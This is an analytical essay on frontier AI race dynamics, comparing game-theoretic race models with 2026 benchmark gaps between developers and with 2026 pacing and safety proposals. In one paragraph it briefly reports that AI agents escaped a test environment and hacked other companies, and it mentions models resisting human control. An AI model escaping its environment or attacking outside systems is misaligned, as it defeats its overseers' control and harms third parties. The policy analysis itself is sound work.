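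Real followers also have options that the game leaves out. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI, participants act as company executives and government leaders. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that participants who think their government is falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the frontrunner. This evidence is informal, since *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) relies on the impressions of three senior facilitators, but it suggests that cutting corners may not be a follower's most dangerous response.

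The most important limit of both experiments is that all the risk in the race game is private. One company's unsafe steps can never set back the other, and a loser's unsafe steps have no consequences at all. The experiments therefore test how a player's position changes the value of a gamble to that player. They don't test what happens when a runner-up endangers everyone, or whether, as Fudenberg and Koh conjecture, a company races for longer after a dangerous rival stops.

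### A test with shared risk

Han and colleagues considered a version of their model in which a disaster also takes some of the safe player's earnings. This made little difference in short races, because a safe player who loses the prize has little else to lose. It made unsafe behaviour more common in long races, because being careful no longer protected a player's earnings. But two unsafe developers faced the same probability of disaster as one, so the risk was not profile-dependent.

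A new experiment could test the conjecture directly. Two companies start at the same level, and each has an account that grows by 5 percent every round it advances. While both advance, each round carries a 6 percent chance of a disaster that empties both accounts. At some point, a lottery permanently stops one company. The other can advance for up to ten more rounds, and the danger ends when that company stops too.

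- **Leader-only risk:** the chance of disaster stays at 6 percent. Another round multiplies the expected value of the remaining company's account by 1.05 × 0.94, or about 0.99, so it should stop.
- **Profile-dependent risk:** each company contributes half the danger, so the chance falls to 3 percent. Another round now multiplies the expected value by 1.05 × 0.97, or about 1.02, so the company should continue. Using all ten rounds would raise its expected payoff by 20 percent, but would give the company that stopped a 26 percent chance of losing everything.

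The conjecture predicts that people will continue for longer in the second case. The lottery matters because players who choose to stop may differ from those who don't. A later version could let players decide when to stop, which would show whether they delay because they expect stopping to embolden their rival.

Half of the pairs under each rule should also compete for a prize that goes to whoever is ahead. This would vary the contest and the shared danger separately, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* does in theory. Random head starts would isolate the effect of position, and adding a third company with its own 3 percent risk would show the effect of another competitor.

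The experiment would need about 1,360 people, four times as many as finished the July experiment. Each of the four conditions would need about 170 players choosing whether to continue, and as many rivals who have stopped, to give the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 65 percent in the share who continue. The screen should also show the current chance of disaster before every choice, because players in the July experiment barely distinguished a maximum risk of 60 percent from one of 90 percent.

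Language models would be cheaper to test than people, but they may be poor substitutes here. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026), groups of six models paid into a common fund and could lose all their savings if the fund fell short. Four of the five models tested paid in about the same amount at every level of risk above zero, and four paid in even when there was no risk. If such models kept racing at the same pace after a rival stopped, that might only mean that they don't respond to shared risk.

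## How far apart developers were in 2026

For real developers, the nearest equivalent to the capability levels in these models is a score on a broad set of tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes one such score, the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index in late October 2026. On that version, the main developers had these scores in October and November:

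| Developer | Model | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 4 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 19 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 | 21 |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1 Flash | 32 | 33 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 33 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 31 | 34 |

The leader's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and Google's from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 57, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points higher, which gives OpenAI a score of 62.

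The top three developers are within 4 points of each other, and the fourth is 15 points further down. Three developers, including the leader, therefore count as close to the leader for any cutoff from 4 to 18 points.

The lower half of the profile is less reliable. SpaceXAI released a stronger model, Grok 4.7, in September. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that it solved 38 percent of the tasks in one of the index's coding tests, compared with 20 percent for Grok 4.6. On long office tasks, it scored only slightly below Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so SpaceXAI probably belongs nearer to Meta and Moonshot than to the bottom of the table. Meta also has a version called Muse Wonder Full, but it can't have scored above 50 when version 5 of the index came out on 27 October, because every model above 50 that day came from Anthropic or OpenAI.

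### From points to months

Points alone don't show how long a follower needs to close a gap. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its own scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Edwards and Emberson of Epoch used this scale to compare closed models with *open-weight* ones, which anyone can download and run. They found the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, up from three months in an October 2025 estimate. The average gap was 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year, longer than the four-month lag they reported.

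Part of the discrepancy may come from how people measure a lag. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, developers release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. Suppose the leader scores 50 in January and 60 in June, and a follower scores 55 in August. The lag is seven months if measured from the leader's January model and two months if measured from its June model. If the leader improved at a steady rate between those releases, the lag is about four and a half months.

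According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers have lagged the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States. The gap looks much smaller in Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American models only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese ones, as reported by Caixin Global (2026). But percentages depend on where a scale starts. On Epoch's scale, where leading models scored about 150 in late 2025, a gap of 8 points is only about 5 percent but represents months of progress.

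These figures go out of date quickly, as Moonshot's case shows. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* reported in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched an American closed model within 93 days and trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index. That gap was correct for the top models in October, but Fable 5.2 had since widened it to 19 points.

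The lag among the leading developers was much shorter. On 28 October, the highest score of any model on the index was 59. OpenAI and Google passed that score on 17 and 18 November, so they were at most three weeks behind the first model to reach their new scores. Anthropic was clearly ahead in points, but OpenAI and Google were almost level with it when the gap is measured in time.

### Whether the top became more crowded

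In late 2024, OpenAI was alone in front with a new kind of model, which reasons at length before it answers. Epoch's list of record-setting reasoning models contains only OpenAI's until March 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead. By 2026 several developers were competing for first place on the Intelligence Index:

| 2026 | Leader | Closest rivals, with points behind |
|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI | Anthropic 1, Google 2 |
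| 10 June | Anthropic | nobody within 4 |
| 17 July | Anthropic | OpenAI 1, Moonshot 3 |
| 12 August | Anthropic | SpaceXAI 2, OpenAI 2 |
| September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Meta 5 |
| 28 October | Google | Anthropic 1, OpenAI 2 |
| 18 November | Anthropic | OpenAI 3, Google 4 |

The January scores are from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, and the August ones are from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Artificial Analysis changed its tests several times during the year, so a point in January isn't equal to a point in November.

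More developers were therefore close to the leader than in late 2024, but the number didn't rise steadily during 2026. The group within 3 points of the leader varied between one and about three developers, and its membership changed more than its size. Five different developers were in it at some point, and two of them, Moonshot and SpaceXAI, had fallen far behind by November.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over its closest rival. Anthropic's lead was almost 5 points in June, 1 point in July and 3 points in November. A leader that adjusted its precautions to its current lead would have had to keep changing them. One that planned further ahead would probably assume that a rival would soon be close, even when its current lead was large.

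### What a score leaves out

The choice of tests can create or remove a gap. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), from 30 September, Google's model and GPT-6 Astra were level at 53. Four weeks later, on version 5 of the index, the same two models were 7 points apart. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight developer went from 3 points to 12 with the same change of tests. (Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights, but Artificial Analysis counted it as open.)

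Rankings also differ from task to task. In late October, five developers each had the leading model on at least one of the nine tests. Moonshot's model led a coding test with 67 percent but scored only 34 percent on scientific research tasks, where OpenAI's scored 63 percent. So a developer that is far behind overall may be at the frontier in one skill, and the overall gap is misleading if that skill is the dangerous one.

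None of the nine tests measures danger directly. They don't test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, whether it would resist human control, or how well its developer protects it from thieves. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, comes somewhat closer because it includes cybersecurity, biology and AI research. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported a different order at the top, with GPT-6.2 Astra first overall although it did badly at software engineering.

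High scores also don't show that a model can do a whole job. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index too, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. If danger begins at some threshold of practical ability, a 3-point gap may put two developers on opposite sides of it or make no difference.

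A score also doesn't show how much computation a model used, and models usually do better when they use more on each answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its lowest setting and 58 on its highest, at ten times the cost. That 23-point difference is larger than the gap between Anthropic and Meta. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task when it scored 65, while Gemini 4 Neon cost $6.44 when it scored 61. Prices are only a rough guide to computation, because developers set them partly for commercial reasons.

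Two developers with equal scores may also have very different amounts of computing power. The one with more can run more copies of its model and more experiments, so it may soon pull ahead. In Gan's model, what labs do with their computing power determines how fast they advance, but the Intelligence Index doesn't measure how much computing power each lab has.

### Public and internal capability

Outsiders can test only the models that developers let them use, and developers hold stronger models than they release. The difference can be large. On 27 October, Google's best score on the index was 50, 8 points behind Anthropic. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google in first place with 59. Google already had that model on 27 October, so its score that day understated its capability by 9 points.

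This also doesn't prove that Google was really ahead on 28 October. Within the next three weeks, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 6 points more than Carbon did that day, and Anthropic probably already had some version of it on 28 October. The public ranking may have been wrong about who led on both days.

Even "released" is a vague term. Google first gave Carbon only to selected users. In June, Claude Fable 5 topped the index while, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), nobody could use it.

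Some developers probably wait longer than others before releasing a model, so public scores can misstate the gaps between them. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes a deployment lag but assumes it is the same for every developer, in which case the public gaps would be out of date but otherwise roughly right. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, each extra month of waiting hides a little over one point of progress. A leader that releases its models three months after they are ready, while its rival releases immediately, is about 3.5 points further ahead than the public scores suggest. If the rival waits instead, it may be ahead without anyone else knowing.

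Developers can't see each other's internal models either. Each knows its own capability level and has a late, partial view of the others'. This situation falls somewhere between two of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues solve, one in which capabilities are public and one in which each team knows only its own.

### From the scores to the models

Even a perfect measure of internal capability would not be enough to apply the race models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a gap of 1 is the amount of capability that a team gives up by taking every precaution. To use Anthropic's 3-point lead over OpenAI, one would have to know how many index points full precautions cost. The disaster risk depends heavily on the answer, here with the same enmity of 0.5 as in the earlier examples:

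| Cost of full precautions | Lead in the model's units | Leader's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 10 points | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 30 points | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The same scores are therefore compatible with a leader that can afford to be completely safe and with one that takes almost no precautions.

Fudenberg and Koh's model of reversible pauses depends on how fast a follower catches up, and it assumes the follower advances at a constant speed. Real developers advance in jumps, and the 2026 data show no steady rate. Google's Argon scored 23 points more than the company's previous model of the same class, released over seven months earlier, and Google then released three more models within seven weeks. SpaceXAI also gained 23 points between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.6, which took it to within 2 points of the leader in August, but it didn't stay that close.

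Small differences in how fast a follower improves can greatly change how long it takes to catch up. Suppose a follower is 8 points behind on Epoch's scale and the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year. The follower catches up in 16 months if it gains 20 points a year and in six months if it gains 30, but never if it gains only 14. A leader deciding whether to wait for its rival would need to know how fast the rival was improving.

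The danger that each developer adds is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, and Fudenberg and Koh's conjecture depends on it. If all eight developers in the first table were equally careful and each created a hazard that doubled with every 5 points on the Intelligence Index, Anthropic would account for 42 percent of the total, OpenAI and Google together for 52 percent, and the other five for 7 percent. If the hazard instead doubled with every 20 points, Anthropic's share would fall to 21 percent and the other five's would rise to 41 percent.

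In the first case, if Anthropic stopped and its existing models became harmless too, that would remove almost half of the danger its rivals face and could embolden them considerably. In the second case, it would remove about a fifth. In either case, a lower-scoring developer that was much less careful than the rest might add more danger than you would expect from its score.

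## Whom the rules and proposals of 2026 would bind

A rule covering only the leading developer would have applied to OpenAI in January 2026, to Google on 28 October and to Anthropic three weeks later. A rule covering every developer above 50 points on the Intelligence Index would have applied to all three in November. Lowering the threshold to 30 points would have covered five more developers, three of them Chinese. In the race models, a rule can lower or raise the risk depending on which developers it covers.

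The first big call for a slowdown came from inside the companies. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of several frontier developers published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. The letter asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would require, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The letter itself set no limits. Its signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across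 Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Four later proposals were more specific. The AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* in August. In September, Amodei (2026) set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on capability itself, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

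| Proposal | Whom it covers | What it limits | Who checks | If an outsider catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Left open | Nothing yet | Left open | Wants an international effort from the start |
| AI Futures Project | Frontier companies in the US | Research computing, the models used for research, or risk | Auditors with access like an employee's | The US can speed up again |
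| Amodei, September | Anthropic, then companies in democracies, then other countries | Rate of progress, from the second step on | Outside evaluators embedded in each company | Seeks a global agreement |
| White House Accord | The six signatories | Nothing about speed | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No speed limit to relax |
| OpenAI, November | Labs that agree | How far AI may exceed human ability | Developers must show adequate safeguards | The outsider can pass the limit first |

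### Rules for the companies in front

The Accord's signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Moonshot is not a signatory, although its November score was the fourth highest, above those of Meta and SpaceXAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) stresses that the commitments are voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and poor alignment, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee oversee those controls. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by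 the end of the year.

Li Gan argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the Accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits can lower the risk only by improving safety work, and in the model faster research offsets part of that improvement. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent with the labs' speed unchanged. But the labs respond by raising research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. The Accord's text says that writing its controls into law may make sense in time. That would make them binding, but each lab would still choose its own speed.

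One possible reply is that audits supply information, which has no value in Gan's model because each lab chooses its speed once and never reacts. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can pace voluntarily if they learn soon enough that a rival has raced in secret. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that if every company trusted the same risk assessments, they could slow down step by step in response to one another, though a single defector could send them all back to racing. But as Gan notes, the Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, and rivals learn nothing from an auditor who reports only to the company's board. The Accord could still become useful for pacing, but probably only if auditors may tell outsiders what they find.

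Amodei's first step is closer to that. Evaluators from groups such as METR would work inside each company, report incidents and examine training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of the others. It could do so with little risk to its competitive position, because inspection by itself doesn't make a company lose its lead. A pause might, and Anthropic has been much less willing to pause alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) relays Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

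Limits on speed therefore come only in Amodei's second step, which covers companies in democratic countries. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are finally advanced enough for researchers to learn from them how alignment fails. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds ever more capable AI.

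### Rules for everyone above a level

A rule with a computing-power threshold covers a trailing developer once it uses that much to train a model. In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could then block a model's release. California's SB 53, a transparency law that Anthropic supported in 2025, similarly applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

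Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but it is an imperfect guide to the capability profile. A follower that copies the leader's methods may reach a dangerous level with less computing power than the leader needed, and so stay under the threshold. Authority to block releases also does little about accidents with a model that a company uses only internally.

The AI Futures Project would act on development directly. Its plan has four options, and it would generally start with the simplest:

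- **A temporary pause.** Companies could, for example, have to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers.
- **Minimum shares.** At least 70 percent of computing power would serve customers and 25 percent would go to published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
- **Older models for research.** Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help to develop new ones.
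- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it, perhaps at 1 percent a month.

An auditor can hardly tell safety research from capability research, since much work is both. The publication requirement in the second option solves this problem by giving companies little reason to cheat. A company that devoted that 25 percent to capability research would use up computing power and have to publish the results, which would help all its rivals.

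The options affect leaders and followers differently. Minimum shares apply the same percentage to every company, so one with ten times the computing power of another keeps ten times as much for research and may well keep its lead. The plan also mentions a variant, a fixed ceiling on the models used for research, which restricts only companies above it and lets followers catch up.

Under the last option, the total risk rises with the number of developers. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months would together create about a 42 percent chance of disaster, if their risks were independent. That is close to the 40 percent the plan gives as an example of what regulation might achieve. Six companies at the same limit would create a 66 percent chance. To keep the total risk from rising, a regulator would have to tighten the limit for each company whenever another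 one reached the frontier.

OpenAI's proposal also sets a capability level, but that level would move. Labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a lab could pass each limit only by showing that its safeguards were adequate. The leading lab would reach each limit first, while followers could keep advancing until they reached it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

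Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. A lab that relied more on reinforcement learning could then have much more capable systems than another lab at the same limit, and the measure wouldn't show the difference.

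### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have made commitments that depend on how capable each developer is. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a promise like this from B would help only somewhat, because C is almost as close to A as B is. B also has to accept that A is close to success and shares B's values, and a bitter rival is unlikely to accept that A shares its values. The promise is therefore weakest when enmity is high, which is when it is most needed in the model.

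Other clauses work in the opposite direction. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so these conditions may have changed.

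The argument for such a clause is reasonable if the danger is misuse, since strict safeguards on a second system may achieve little once a similar one is available to everyone. It is much less convincing for accidents. The clause also gives the least careful developer influence over everyone else. If D, by far the least careful of the four developers, reached 0.75 and released its system, A, B and C could all cite the release as a reason to relax their safeguards.

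TIME reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February promised to delay development if the company considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, taking more care when it can give up some of its lead. But first place changed hands several times in 2026, and developers can't see each other's internal models. If several companies had such a clause, each might sincerely believe that another was ahead, and none would slow down.

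### Four measures for four developers

A government facing developers A to D, with capability levels of 1.0, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.3, could restrain only A, merge A and B, make every developer disclose internal progress, or restrain the three near the frontier (A, B and C). The next table shows the disaster risk under three of these measures.

The figures for Armstrong and colleagues use an enmity of 0.5. Those for *Racing to Ruin* use the earlier contest for shares of a prize. They treat A, B and C as equal at 1.0, count only the danger beyond that point, and assume that firms race as far as the model allows. D affects that column only in the last row. Gan's figures are for three equal labs. The models define danger differently, so figures can be compared only within a column.

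| Measure | Armstrong and colleagues | *Racing to Ruin* | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 81% | 75% |
| Restrain only A | 90% | 73% | 57% |
| Merge A and B | 50% | 71% | 53% |
| Restrain A, B and C | 0% | 0%, or 56% if D keeps going | 6% |

#### Restraining only A

The models disagree most about rules that bind only some developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if a regulator makes only the leader, A, raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.5, B can now win with a safety just below 0.3, which is worth more to it than losing to A (0.3 compared with 0.25). But C is only 0.05 behind B and would undercut it in turn, so B's safety drops to 0.1 and the risk rises from 60 to 90 percent.

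In *Racing to Ruin*, restraining the leader, A, lowers the risk because the race ends sooner, but a second close rival, C, removes most of that benefit. If B were A's only rival, stopping A at 1.0 would cut the risk from 71 to 41 percent, because B would pull ahead, soon have little left to win from A, and stop at 2.33. With C alongside, B still has a rival to beat, and the two can race on to about 3.5.

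These figures assume leader-only risk. If A and B are instead the only racers and each creates half of the hazard, stopping A makes the race safer for B, which then continues to 3.37 instead of 2.33. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture this effect. Yet in this example the risk rises only from 41 to 45 percent, because B alone creates half as much hazard at every level as A and B together.

A rule that binds only A might also prevent cooperation that would have happened without it. In the main example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which has a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold, pacing alongside A is worth 0.40 to B and racing against A is worth 0.345. B therefore keeps to the pace if it expects A to race in response to cheating. But if the law holds A to the pace whatever B does, A can't respond that way, and B does better by racing unopposed, which is worth 0.417.

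#### Merging A and B

In most of the models, a merger lowers the risk, though the reduction can be small. In the earlier example where firms divide resources between speed and safety, merging two of four equal firms lowers the risk from 26.5 to 24.5 percent.

In Polborn's model, by contrast, having fewer players increases the pressure to loosen restrictions if the players fear a catastrophe much more than they want to win. If winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, going from four players to three increases that pressure by about 18 percent.

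In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the merger's effect on A's willingness to wait depends on how B and C decide. Before the merger, A waits if there is at least a 53 percent chance that both B and C will then cooperate. Afterwards A faces only C, but it needs a 73 percent chance because C is further behind and A would give up a larger lead by waiting. If B and C decide independently, each already had to be about 73 percent likely to cooperate, so the merger changes nothing. If they would have acted alike, the merger makes A less willing to wait.

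#### Disclosing internal progress

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disclosure has no effect if it only confirms the profile, but if it reveals that B has an internal model at 0.95, A cuts its safety from 0.4 to 0.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer once luck plays a large enough part. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster disclosure never makes pacing harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, a modest improvement in disclosure can remove the only safe equilibrium between firms that hardly trust each other.

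Part of this disagreement concerns what developers disclose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader becomes reckless when it learns how close its rival is, whereas the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* need to know whether anybody has exceeded the agreed pace. An auditor could report that a developer is keeping to an agreed limit without revealing its exact level. This might provide much of the benefit of disclosure with less danger, although a rival could still learn something from a report that a developer had reached the limit.

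#### Restraining everyone near the frontier

The results of all three models support this measure, but the form of the restraint matters. If A, B and C all have to take full precautions, A still wins and does so safely. If a ceiling instead holds all three at 0.75, they are tied, and Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that they will abandon safety altogether to win. The model doesn't treat advanced systems as more dangerous, so it can't represent the main purpose of a ceiling. Even so, a ceiling that brings developers level may need safety requirements alongside it.

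The other weakness is that a rule naming today's three leaders leaves out D. At a capability of 0.3, D would rather let A win safely than undercut it. Above 0.5, D would prefer to win with lower safety. At 0.6, it would take the lead with a safety of 0.6 and a disaster risk of 40 percent. In *Racing to Ruin*, D adds no danger until it passes 1.0, but if left free, it continues alone to 2.84. A rule that names only today's leaders therefore fails later. A rule that covers every developer above a certain capability can still work if the threshold is low enough, which in the first model means at or below 0.5, half the leader's capability.

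### Protecting the companies already ahead

The most common objection to Amodei's proposals is that they would suit Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. In June, Axios had already expected Anthropic to be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

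The models give this objection some support. Gan's common rule delays every lab equally, which would preserve the leader's advantage when developers are unequal. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader acts safely because its lead is secure, so such a rule may work partly by protecting incumbents. Someone who worries about concentrated power could reasonably reject it for that reason. A ceiling that followers can reach is fairer to them, but it produces the crowded frontier that Armstrong and colleagues fear.

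Who sets the pace matters for this objection. The AI Futures Project notes that limits on computing power apply equally to all frontier companies, whereas a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, because they depend on judgement. Amodei's June proposal would restrict the power to block releases to the four named dangers and add protections against favouritism.

### Antitrust law

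Competitors that agree to slow down are restricting what they offer customers, which is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but they propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

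Antitrust law allows some cooperation between competitors even without an exemption. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance under which qualifying joint research and standard-setting get a *rule of reason* review, which weighs benefits against harm to competition. An agreement on safety standards or research speed differs from one on prices, but Gan doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Even the Accord may raise concerns, because its signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards. A government-imposed limit avoids much of the problem, because companies can comply without an agreement with their rivals. A merger of A and B would face its own antitrust objections.

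### Foreign rivals

A domestic rule leaves foreign developers in D's position. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted. Much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models, and China would lose both sources in a halt. The group also argues that racing may not protect the lead, because US companies' security is too weak to stop a determined state from stealing their best models.

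A year is long enough to matter in Gan's model, where the best common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months cuts the risk from 75 to 47 percent. The AI Futures Project illustrates a fall from 75 to 40 percent, but the two figures are not independent, because Gan's calibration borrows from that illustration. A plan to speed up again when the rival gets close would restart the race near the frontier, where the danger is likely to be greatest.

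A longer slowdown would need China's agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the US should therefore be ready to use threats to get a mutual one. Amodei also wants international coordination, but with continued export controls. These aims conflict. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the follower races until it catches up and only then slows down, so a leader that insists on keeping its lead gives the follower little reason to join.

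### Lost benefits

Slowing AI would also delay whatever good it does. Amodei, who hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, describes a father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view more than he argues for it. But even a modest chance of such cures makes a delay of several years a serious loss.

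Developers would also bear costs. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that a company earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors match it. Each week of delayed release shortens that period. A company loses less if the rule also delays its competitors, which is another reason for it to prefer a rule that covers all its close rivals.

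Under limits on research, people keep the models they already have but get better ones later. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares would leave at least 70 percent of computing power to serve customers, compared with 45 percent in Gan's full-speed race. Gan's best common rule delays better models by more than four years and reduces the risk by 69 percentage points, 28 of which come from the first 12 months. On average, each later month reduces the risk by less than half as much, so the case for a delay of about a year is considerably stronger than the case for four.
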